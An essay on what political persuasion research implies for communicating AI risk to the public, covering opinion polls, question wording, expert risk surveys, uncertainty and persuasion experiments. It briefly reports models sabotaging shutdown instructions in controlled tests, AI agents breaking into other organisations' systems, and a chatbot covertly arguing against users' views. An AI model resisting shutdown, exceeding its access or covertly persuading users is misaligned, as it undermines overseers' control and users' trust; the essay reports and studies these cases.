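# What political persuasion research implies for communicating AI risk to the public

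## What the public thinks about AI risk and what a message can change

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes serious harm. Scientists, campaigners, company leaders and government officials are trying to tell the public about it, but they disagree about how large it is, and most of the public can't check their claims. Political scientists and psychologists have spent decades studying similar efforts in election campaigns, the 2016 referendum on Britain's membership of the European Union, and climate change communication. Their findings show when facts and warnings change minds, and they apply to anyone explaining AI risk, whatever that person thinks of the danger.

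AI risk covers several kinds of harm. Everyday harms are those people already meet or expect soon, such as lost jobs, fraud, bias and harm to children. People may also misuse AI to make biological weapons or attack computer systems. Loss of control means that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not set and resists correction. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that researchers have already documented advanced models sabotaging shutdown instructions in controlled tests. Extinction risk is the possibility that advanced AI leads to the death of all humans. People who take it seriously usually trace it to misuse or loss of control.

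Suppose a retired engineer from an AI company makes a two-minute video about those shutdown tests. A viewer might learn that the tests took place and how they turned out. She might start to think it likely that people will lose control of an AI system, or worry more. She might move AI up her list of issues at the next election, which would be a change in salience, the importance people give an issue relative to others. Or she might come to support a law that requires an off switch. Knowledge, belief that a harm is likely, worry, salience and support for a policy are five different outcomes, and a message can change one without changing the others. Only knowledge can be judged correct or incorrect. If the video worries viewers more because they now wrongly believe the models escaped from the laboratory, it has made their knowledge less accurate.

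Framing is the choice of which aspect of an issue a message emphasises. The engineer in the video could present the same tests as a product-safety failure or as a threat to national security. The messenger is whoever delivers the message, and viewers might respond differently to the same script if the chief executive of the company that built the model read it out. The persuasion effect is the average difference in opinion that a message causes, compared with people who did not receive it. If 60% of viewers favour the off-switch law, and 57% of similar people who never saw the video favour it too, the effect is 3 percentage points. Most of the 60% would have held that view without the video. Randomised experiments provide the comparison group by using chance to decide who sees a message. An ordinary poll has no such group, so it can measure what an audience thinks before seeing a message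 but not the message's effect.

### Belief, worry and priority in the 2026 polls

Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll of 3,008 registered US voters that the magazine The Argument ran between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In it, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Since 25% of the sample thought extinction likely but didn't put AI in their top two, about 2% did both. So perhaps a third of the voters who put AI in their top two also thought extinction likely, compared with 27% of voters in general. Rounding makes that fraction uncertain, but whether voters think AI will cause extinction seems to have surprisingly little to do with whether they make it a priority.

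People can care about AI and still leave it out when asked to name only two issues, especially when groceries and rent are so expensive. In October, the polling centre AP-NORC let 1,119 adults name AI alongside other issues that mattered for their vote in the midterm elections, and 35% did, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). The economy was named by 85% and health care by 69%. AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues in Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, a slide presentation by a US firm that also tests which videos win support for Democrats, although it had risen more than any other issue in the past year. AI ranks far below household costs on all of these measures.

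Worry is far more common than the belief that extinction is likely. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from late September, 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The total of 73% is far higher than The Argument's 27%. Some of the gap may exist because Quinnipiac polled after a run of public warnings about rogue AI agents, and because it surveyed adults rather than registered voters. Most of it probably comes from the question, since people can be concerned about something they think is unlikely, as they are when they insure against a house fire. A campaigner who quotes the 73% as the share of Americans who expect catastrophe is misreporting it.

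Support for rules is wider still. Quinnipiac found 86% in favour of making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Many of those people must have harms other than extinction in mind, perhaps those covered in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Of the 1,320 adults it surveyed in June and July, 69% expected AI to have a negative effect on privacy and data security over the next ten years, 61% on children's safety online and 58% on jobs. Hostility to AI as a whole does not explain these answers, since 57% in the spring round of the same study expected it to do good in medical research. A campaigner for safety rules in the United States therefore starts with a public that mostly supports them but is mostly thinking about risks other than extinction.

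The outcomes also change separately over time. Between the two Annenberg rounds, about four months apart, opposition to new data centres in the respondent's own area rose from 49% to 61%, while the share expecting AI to be bad for the country went from 42% to 39%, well within the margin of error. Nearly all the respondents were the same people both times, so a change in who answered can't explain the difference.

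In the longest series on worry about AI, the Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans almost every year since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share saying so was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then jumped to 52% in 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since, and was 52% in June 2026. In a separate Gallup (2026) series, the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Warnings about AI grew louder over these three years, but there was very little net change on either question. That does not prove the warnings failed, because nobody knows where opinion would have gone without them.

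All these figures describe Americans, who may be unusually uneasy about AI. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reported that concern was lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed. A communicator in one of those countries should not assume that the public is already as concerned as Americans are.

### How the wording of a question moves the answer

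Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that recruited their respondents at random. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five, but the size of the gap depended heavily on whether people could choose a middle answer. When Gallup included the option that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, 52% chose it, 39% said AI does more harm, and 9% said it does more good. Quinnipiac offered no middle answer in September, and 53% said harm and 34% said good. The comparison is imperfect because Gallup asked about society and Quinnipiac asked about people's day-to-day lives. Still, the middle answer seems to attract mainly mild optimists, so a pollster who includes it will find a higher ratio of negative to positive views.

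A Blue Rose Research slide reports opposite results for two questions about AI, both attributed to an online survey of 8,559 people in January 2026. On the long-term impact of AI on society, 18% were optimistic and 39% pessimistic. On "the future development" of AI, 44% were optimistic and 41% pessimistic. In its March survey of 6,594 people, 52% were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job in the next year, and 56% were concerned that this would happen because of AI. The second figure should not be higher, since anyone who loses a job to AI has lost a job. Naming a vivid cause apparently added a few points of worry.

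In three polls, about two-thirds of respondents said AI was advancing too fast, once differences in the answer options are taken into account. In January, 57% told Blue Rose that AI was advancing too fast, 26% that the pace was right and 2% that it was too slow, while 15% were not sure. Excluding the unsure raises the "too fast" share to 67%. YouGov (2026) found 71% in May, but its three published answers add up to 100%, leaving no share for the unsure. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports 64% in an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 randomly recruited adults in late September.

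A worry can also look less common when a poll makes people choose between it and another. Most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). When Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, 33% picked autonomous AI agents and 52% picked humans using AI to do harm. These results are compatible because Quinnipiac measured only which worry people put first, and those who picked human misuse may also worry about AI acting on its own.

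The AI Policy Institute's survey shows most clearly how much people's answers depend on the alternative they are offered. The institute, which campaigns on AI policy, surveyed 1,007 likely US voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. Many questions described two policies and asked respondents to choose one or say they were not sure.

| Policy | Alternative on offer | Chose the policy | Chose the alternative |
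|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards | No regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards | Ban on AI more powerful than today's | 66% | 21% |
| Ban on AI more powerful than today's | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Ban on local data centres | Data centres with no AI-specific rules | 57% | 21% |
| Ban on local data centres | Data centres with safeguards | 38% | 47% |

The wording of the options partly explains the 78% to 8% result. The standards option would require companies to prevent their models from being used to make bioweapons or from escaping human control, while the no-regulation option would place all responsibility for illegal activity on users. Few people will favor the second option when they see it beside the first.

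The institute kept the wording of a data centre ban the same and changed only the alternative. Support for the ban fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative included safeguards. These combined safety requirements, security standards, transparency rules, protection against extreme risks and help for workers such as retraining, so we can't tell which of them reduced support for the ban. Support for a ban on more powerful AI varied even more, from 63% when the only alternative was no regulation to 21% when it was mandatory standards.

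Opposition is higher still when a question about data centres offers no alternative. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reported for Gallup that seven in ten opposed having one nearby. Opposition varies with the question, so no single figure is the true level. For a council deciding whether to admit a data centre under strict conditions, the 38% is the most relevant figure, because that question comes closest to the choice it faces. A campaigner who quotes the seven in ten at the same meeting is citing answers to a question that didn't mention those conditions.

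The institute's most striking numbers came from agree-or-disagree statements. For example, 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch. Survey researchers distrust this format because some respondents agree with almost any statement. Respondents also weren't told what the off switch would cost or how it would work. On eight other questions about federal oversight, which used different formats, support ranged from 59% to 78%.

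The institute's respondents came from opt-in panels, which anyone can join, and the stated margin of error of 4.2 points does not cover the ways in which people who sign up for surveys differ from people who don't. Roser left such polls out of his comparison, citing one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3% did. The same caution applies to Blue Rose's online panels. Better samples do support the institute's general finding that the public wants more regulation, though 78% is a poor estimate of how many people do. In the Annenberg survey, which recruited at random, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% said it had done too much.

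### What polls leave unknown about understanding

Few pollsters test what people know about AI. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports on a survey that did, covering 5,154 US adults in July 2026, again without random recruitment. In it, 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works. Respondents then judged 12 statements about AI as accurate or inaccurate, and their average score was 48%. Guessing would average 50%, though that comparison is too harsh if respondents could also answer "not sure". Among people who use AI every day, 82% said they understood the basics, and their average score was 49%. Asking people whether they understand AI is evidently a poor way to measure their knowledge, and using AI often does not mean knowing more about it.

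Even a good score on such a test would be little evidence that someone understands AI risk, because a person can know how a chatbot works and have no idea why some researchers fear losing control of one. The extinction questions record people's conclusions but not their reasoning. The 27% in The Argument's poll all gave the same answer, but some may have pictured an engineered virus, some a war that machines start by mistake, and some a film they once saw. A message that corrected the ideas people took from films might well lower the 27%, even though it would improve public understanding.

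An answer also doesn't show how firmly someone holds it. Annenberg measured the correlation between the same people's answers in its two rounds. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else, and 0 would mean that the earlier answers were no guide to the later ones. The correlation was 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the country and 0.55 for local data centres. Some of the movement comes from people changing their minds, and some comes from people who had not thought much about the question before the survey.

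Finding out whether a message improved understanding requires testing understanding directly. For the engineer's video, a survey could ask viewers where the shutdown tests took place, what the models did, and what would have to go wrong for the same behaviour to hurt anyone outside a laboratory. The last question works best if it is open-ended, because a list of options would reveal the reasoning it is meant to test. A comparison group that never saw the video should answer the same questions, since some people will already know the answers.

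## Deciding what to claim when experts disagree

A test of whether people understand AI risk needs correct answers, and nobody knows the correct probability of catastrophe. If a viewer of the engineer's video puts it at 1% or at 40%, no one can show that she is wrong. A test can instead check whether she knows what AI systems have done, what researchers found when they tested them, how far experts disagree, and why. While experts are this divided, accurate public understanding consists mainly of knowing these things, and people who know them can still reach very different estimates of the probability.

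### What surveys of AI researchers found

Campaigners often quote surveys by AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers four times since 2016. According to the *FAQ* about its methods, the group wrote in 2023 to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15%. To avoid hearing mainly from worried researchers, AI Impacts did not mention risk in the invitation and paid respondents. Each respondent saw one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. The median answer was 5% on two questions and 10% on the third.

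*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports 1,321 answers to a question about the probability that AI would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. The median was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. A campaigner who says that AI researchers see a 5% chance of extinction misstates the result, because the figure also covers permanent disempowerment, and leaves out that about one respondent in 20 said 70% or more.

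Critics suspect that worried researchers were more likely to reply. AI Impacts checked this by looking only at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and their median estimate was also 5%. This is good evidence that already worried researchers did not produce the overall median, but the 85% who didn't take part could still differ in some other way.

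A team at University College London appears to have found the opposite. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a summer 2024 survey of 4,260 AI researchers, only 3% of whom named existential risk when asked an open question about their worries. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, a member of the team, concluded that the survey "suggests not". That conclusion is too strong, because a researcher can think there is a 5% chance of extinction and still answer "misinformation", just as many voters in The Argument's poll thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two issues. The London survey also had a response rate of 4%, according to AI Impacts, though AI Impacts is a rival and not a neutral judge.

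*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This is an opinion about policy, which someone could hold whether they put the risk at 2% or 50%. Anyone quoting the result should also give the survey's sample and response rate.

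Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median estimate at a Harvard event on AI existential risk was around 50% before the discussion began. People who attend such an event are probably more worried than most.

People may check a campaigner's number by asking a chatbot, and they will probably get 10%. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers gave. The models were probably trained on published surveys, so their agreement adds no independent evidence, but a user could easily mistake it for expert consensus. A campaigner who drafts with a chatbot has the same problem, as well as the false claims that persuasive chatbots tend to make.

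### Where named researchers stand

The public mostly hears from individuals. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) shows his post with 24 million views. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high". In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026), Paul Christiano, a veteran safety researcher, gave no number but said he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control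 very soon.

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared computing's highest prize for their work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists their estimates of the risk from AI as 10–20% for Hinton, 20% for Bengio and below 0.01% for LeCun. LeCun's estimate is at least a thousand times lower than the other two, so knowing how to build these systems evidently does not settle how dangerous they are.

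Some of the spread comes from people estimating different things. The same list has Christiano at 46%, a figure he published in 2023 as his probability that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the probability that most humans would die in that period at 20%.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that those least familiar with AI safety ideas were also the least worried. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that an AI system with almost any goal will have reason to preserve itself and gather resources. People who are worried take this to mean that their opponents haven't done the reading, but the pattern may also arise because people who already fear AI are more likely to read about its dangers. In the AI Impacts survey, those who had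 barely thought about the subject gave the same median as everyone else. Field also describes two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people control and another that sees it as an agent they may not be able to control, and this disagreement would remain even if everyone read the same papers.

Some critics reject numerical estimates of extinction risk. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, considered the extinction question badly posed and declined to take the AI Impacts survey, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The journalist Shendruk (2026) argued in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that a figure such as Hubinger's 10% sounds scientific but has no data behind it. Conitzer (2026), who studies the danger, conceded part of this in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, writing that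 researchers lack clear frameworks for thinking about what would happen if AI systems began designing better ones.

AI Impacts accepts that its respondents' guesses are probably unreliable as forecasts. It defends asking for them on the grounds that many people had assumed nobody working in AI was worried, and the answers disproved that. This seems right, and it means communicators should use the answers as evidence that many researchers take catastrophe seriously, but not as evidence of how likely catastrophe is.

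### Sorting statements before wording them

Experts disagree mainly about forecasts and value judgments, so a communicator can be much firmer about documented events and test results. Labeling each statement in a draft as one of these four types shows which claims can be made firmly. A sentence that contains two types needs to be split.

- **Documented events** have happened outside a test, and someone has left a record of them. The communicator should give the date and the organisation, and leave out "may" and "reportedly" if the record is sound. Hedging a well-established fact misleads people too.
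- **Test results** describe what particular models did in conditions that researchers set up. The wording should mention the test, keep to the past tense, and say "some models" if only some did it.
- **Forecasts** need an owner, a defined event, a date if the forecaster gave one, and a probability if there is one. If other experts disagree sharply, the audience should hear that as well.
- **Value judgments** include whether a 5% risk is acceptable and how much medical progress is worth delaying to reduce it. No evidence can settle these alone, and AI researchers have no special authority over them, so speakers should present them as their own.

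Consider a paragraph that a campaign group might post:

> AI systems are already hacking into computers, and they refuse to be switched off. Soon they will be building their own successors without us. Experts say there is a 10% chance that this kills everyone by 2030. We have to stop it now.

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) notes that AI agents operated by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' systems in 2026. Naming the companies makes the hacking claim more accurate and more convincing, because readers can look it up. "They refuse to be switched off" describes what some models did in controlled tests as if AI systems in general did it.

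The sentence about successors presents a forecast as a fact. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes the help AI already gives researchers from a sustained process in which AI systems do most of the work of improving AI with little human direction. AI's help to researchers has been demonstrated, but the sustained process remains uncertain.

The 10% figure is the worst error because no expert quoted above made that claim. Hubinger gave a probability above 10%, but over a decade. Coxon mentioned the end of the decade without giving a probability. The researchers in the 2023 survey gave a median of 5%, with no date, for a broader outcome. It is easy to merge such claims by accident. Shendruk, while criticising Hubinger's estimate, restated it as a chance that AI will destroy humanity by 2030, which is about six years earlier than Hubinger's deadline. Davila Montenegro (2026),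 in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, warned of the same thing happening to Coxon's "could".

The last sentence is a value judgment, and "it" might mean one product or the whole industry. A revised version could read:

> In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' computer systems. In controlled tests, some advanced models have sabotaged instructions to shut down. AI already helps to build better AI, and more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies have warned that it could advance faster than our ability to control it. Nobody knows how likely AI development is to end in disaster. In a 2023 survey, half of the AI researchers who answered put the chance that AI wipes out or permanently disempowers humanity at 5% or less, but about one in 20 put it at 70% or more. We think even 5% is far too high, and we want independent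 inspectors to approve each new model before its makers use it to build the next.

The employees' warning comes from *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatories. They wrote of "a real risk" and gave no probability, which probably made it easier for people with different estimates to sign. The revision doesn't add a probability.

It is also about three times as long as the original. A speaker with only 20 seconds should cut whole claims, starting with the forecasts, and keep the qualifications on the rest.

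### What admitting uncertainty does to trust

Qualifications like these seem to reduce an audience's trust less than many communicators fear. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five studies with 5,780 participants, including an experiment on the BBC News website. Participants saw figures such as the number of unemployed, either alone, with a numerical range, or with a sentence saying that the true number could be higher or lower. Both additions made people see the figure as less certain, but trust fell only slightly, and mostly among those who read the vague sentence. When the only qualification was a word such as "about" or "estimated", people didn't notice any uncertainty.

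For a measured quantity, then, a range is better than a general disclaimer. Ranges may work less well for forecasts. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023) describes an experiment on predictions of COVID-19 deaths, in which people who saw a range trusted scientists less than people who saw a single number. A prediction about AI is more like a forecast of deaths than an unemployment count.

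People interpret ranges differently. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (2019) reports that in studies of environmental health risks, between 25% and 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty or incompetence. The review also describes small focus groups on breast cancer screening, where a confidence interval confused women in the less-educated groups and reduced their trust in the information.

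"Between 0% and 70%" could easily have that effect because it sounds like a failed measurement, when it actually describes disagreement between experts. The sample paragraph therefore counts researchers instead of giving a range, though nobody seems to have tested that wording for AI risk. Even if admitting the disagreement reduces trust somewhat, a single confident number would lead the audience to trust something untrue.

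### False alarms and missed ones

A communicator can also lose trust later, when a predicted disaster fails to arrive. The closest evidence comes from tornado warnings in the United States, about three-quarters of which are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with higher false-alarm rates, after allowing for other differences. When the rate was one standard deviation higher, roughly a typical difference between areas, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher, probably because people had stopped taking shelter.

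*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern states and found no such pattern. The false-alarm rate in a respondent's county did not predict whether they reported taking shelter, and most respondents had little idea what the rate was. Casualty records are harder to dispute than survey answers, but areas with many false alarms may differ from others in ways that Simmons and Sutter could not measure. False alarms probably do some harm, but perhaps less than forecasters fear.

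Tornado warnings also come often enough for residents to learn from them, but extinction warnings never will. The public will judge AI forecasters on whatever dated predictions they make. If nothing terrible has happened by 2031, few people will remember that Coxon wrote "could", and opponents will have reason to bring up the date, as Leave campaigners did with the Treasury's Brexit forecasts. A forecaster who gives a disaster a 10% chance thinks there is a 90% chance it won't happen. Forecasters can give the audience a fairer test by saying so in advance and by naming a year only when they have an argument for that year in particular.

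Forecasters can also expect too little, and on AI capabilities this has been the more common mistake. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months. The public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher did not expect AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, until about 2054. AI appears to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, and by October it had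 solved hundreds of other important open problems.

Todd had argued in a 2025 article that human-level AI by 2030 was a real possibility, so the result supports his view, but he reports his own misses in detail. Exceptions include *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast progress, which overestimated the pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write it, calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they described, and later raised this to about 75%. Still, a communicator who reassures people that AI predictions always turn out to be hype contradicts the recent record.

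Being right about AI capabilities doesn't make someone right about extinction, although some campaigners argue that people who were right about the first should be believed about the second. Suppose two researchers agree that there is an 80% chance of AI taking over AI research by 2030. One thinks that people would then have a 1% chance of permanently losing control, and the other thinks 25%, so their overall estimates are 0.8% and 20%. If AI does take over the research, these rise to 1% and 25%, which still differ by a factor of 25. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly gets close to LeCun's tiny estimate by setting one of four component probabilities at 50% and the other three at 1% each.

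By Todd's own scoring, AI improved much faster than most forecasters expected, but they were right that it would have no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Someone who correctly predicted AI's test scores and inferred mass unemployment from them would have been wrong.

Fast progress increases the risk if safety research takes a fixed number of years, because researchers then have less time to finish it. A communicator can say this, and can add that the speed of progress has repeatedly surprised experts. The survey respondents who badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics come from the same field as those who gave the 5% median, so that figure could also be badly wrong, in either direction.

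## Estimating how far a message can move opinion, and testing it

Even an accurate message usually changes few minds. Political campaigns spend billions of dollars on persuasion, and researchers have measured its effects in hundreds of randomised experiments. Most of the average effects fall between zero and 3 percentage points, and a video about AI risk probably won't move opinion much more than that.

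### What political campaigns achieve

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones. In these experiments, real campaigns contacted randomly chosen voters by letter, phone or visit. Contact in the last two months before a US general election changed the vote by an average of 0.13 points, or about one vote for every 800 people contacted, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The nine new experiments tested doorstep conversations by the canvassing organisation Working America, and nearly all of them also found no effect on election day.

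Campaigns that contacted voters earlier moved them by an average of about 2 points when the effect was measured immediately, though this average is uncertain. In the few studies that measured again later, the effect had disappeared.

Campaign contact had larger effects on ballot measures, which ask people to vote on a policy, moving votes by an average of 3.2 points, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 5.0. Twelve of the 23 estimates come from one study of mailings, where the effects ran from slightly below zero to 2.8 points, so a leaflet may move votes by less than 3.2 points. An off-switch law for AI is more like a ballot measure than a presidential candidate, at least until the parties take opposite sides on it.

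Political advertisements have small effects even when people have to watch them. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) ran 59 experiments on 34,000 people during the 2016 presidential campaign. Each week, some participants watched new campaign advertisements and others watched one for car insurance. The campaign advertisements moved vote choice by an average of 0.7 points, which could be due to chance. Effects were similar for Democrats, Republicans and independents, and for attack and positive advertisements. These results give campaigners little reason to hope that a small average hides a large effect on the right audience.

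A larger archive of tests suggests more scope for skill in persuasion. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, analysed every test that 51 left-leaning campaigns had run with the company Swayable in 2018 and 2020, covering 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 people. The average advertisement moved vote choice by 2.3 percentage points in the 2018 races for Congress and other offices below president, 1.2 points in the equivalent 2020 races, and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. Advertisements were often 50% more or less persuasive than average. Choosing a good one can therefore matter a great deal to a campaign that reaches millions of people, even though the difference for each viewer is tiny.

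Hewitt and colleagues found that popular theories were little help in predicting which advertisements would work. No feature they examined, such as negativity, new facts, appeals to anger or testimonials, reliably predicted success, and features that went with larger effects in 2018 did not do so in 2020. This evidence does not support a consultant's promise that a certain style always works.

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026), in *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, instead removed all political advertisements from some users' feeds for the six weeks before the 2020 election. Their experiments included 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. Facebook users who kept the advertisements saw about 23 a week. Removing them had no detectable effect on what people knew about politics, how they felt about Donald Trump, or whether they voted.

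This is weaker evidence against persuasion than it looks, because campaigns aimed most of the advertisements at their own supporters. Among presidential advertisements on Facebook, 46% were appeals for donations and only 26% were meant to persuade. The advertising may also have been worth its price, since the results are compatible with up to 30 extra votes per $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about six for television. Very cheap advertising can be worth its price even if its effect is too small for a study of this size to detect.

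### Why unfamiliar issues move more

By the end of a presidential race, most voters have heard the main arguments and kept the ones they care about. They also know each candidate's party, which for many of them decides their vote. Kalla and Broockman think this explains why contact from campaigns late in the race has so little effect. Someone who has never considered a question has more to learn from a message about it.

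Four experiments during the 2020 presidential election support this explanation. They tested 291 messages on 113,742 people, according to Democracy Chronicles' *Voters can be persuaded to switch candidate support with new info*, and people were easier to persuade about candidates they knew less about. In *When Information About Candidates Persuades Voters*, the political scientist Joshua Kalla told Grossmann that specific information about Joe Biden worked especially well. Voters probably knew less about Biden than about his opponent, who had been president for almost four years. Messages with more information were also more persuasive in these experiments, but Hewitt and colleagues found at best limited evidence that facts helped real advertisements. Information probably helps most when it is new to the audience, and voters have often already heard the facts in campaign advertisements.

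Most Americans already have a general attitude to AI, but they probably know much less about the reasons for concern, since even most of the AI experts in Field's survey had not heard of instrumental convergence. A video warning that AI is dangerous therefore repeats what its viewers have heard many times, but an explanation of what happened in a shutdown test may be new to them.

The most direct evidence on familiarity comes from the Harvard event on extinction and similar risks. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience's median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70% after a talk and a two-sided discussion. People who already knew the subject changed their views less. The survey had no comparison group and the audience was not typical, so the 20-point rise is a poor forecast of the effect of a video in a social media feed.

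A short message about a specific AI policy seems likely to move opinion by about 1 to 3 points, as a first guess. That estimate should probably fall as more people hear the arguments. If the AI companies' warnings and the midterm campaigns have already made a claim familiar to 2026 audiences, even a 2024 test may overstate the message's effect now.

### Receiving a message and accepting it

A message has to reach people before it can persuade them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured how much this matters by giving 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could raise the subject without arousing suspicion. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then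 had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The open conversation moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 21 points, and the eight weeks of covert argument moved it by 1 point. Four in ten people in the covert group never saw the subject mentioned. Even among those who received the arguments, the estimated effect was only about a fifth as large as the open conversation's. A passing remark evidently persuades much less than a sustained discussion. The covert conversations contained a median of 54 words in sentences that named the policy, compared with 212 in the open ones.

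The 21-point effect is exceptional, and the researchers measured it right after a conversation that they had paid people to have and that few would otherwise choose. Slipping AI risk into conversations about something else is not a good alternative, because the covert chatbot was ineffective, and users found it more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the cost of both steps in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. In their first experiment, 5,198 people talked to a chatbot, watched a three-minute video of a teacher, or watched an unrelated video. The chatbot and the teacher both argued that immigrants without legal status should pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. Each raised support by about 13 points immediately, and about 5 points remained five weeks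 later. A second experiment, with 5,267 people and three issues, compared a newer chatbot with real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. The chatbot was again no more persuasive than the advertisements.

The researchers then estimated what it would cost to persuade people outside an experiment. They assumed that an advertisement would keep only 1% of its effect in ordinary life, where viewers aren't paid to watch closely. That would reduce the lasting effect from 5 percentage points to 0.05, or one person in 2,000. At $50 for 1,000 showings, persuading one voter would cost $100.

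For chatbots, the main cost was finding people willing to talk. Recruiting through ads on Meta's platforms, such as Facebook, cost $3.68 per conversation, or $2.64 if users also received a $1 reward. Recruiting through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, cost $2.39. If the lasting effect is 5 points, that works out to between $48 and $74 per persuaded voter.

This makes chatbots look cheaper, but the researchers reduced the effect of advertisements by 99% and did not reduce the effect of chatbots. The remaining 1% was the lowest estimate from 12 experts they had asked about online video advertisements, and the median estimate was 14%. Applying the same discounts to both methods changes the result completely.

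| Share of the experimental effect that survives in ordinary life | Cost per persuaded voter, advertisements | Cost per persuaded voter, chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for advertisements, 100% for chatbots (Chen and colleagues) | $100 | $48–74 |
| 14% for advertisements, 100% for chatbots | $7 | $48–74 |
| 14% for both | $7 | $340–530 |
| 1% for both | $100 | $4,800–7,400 |

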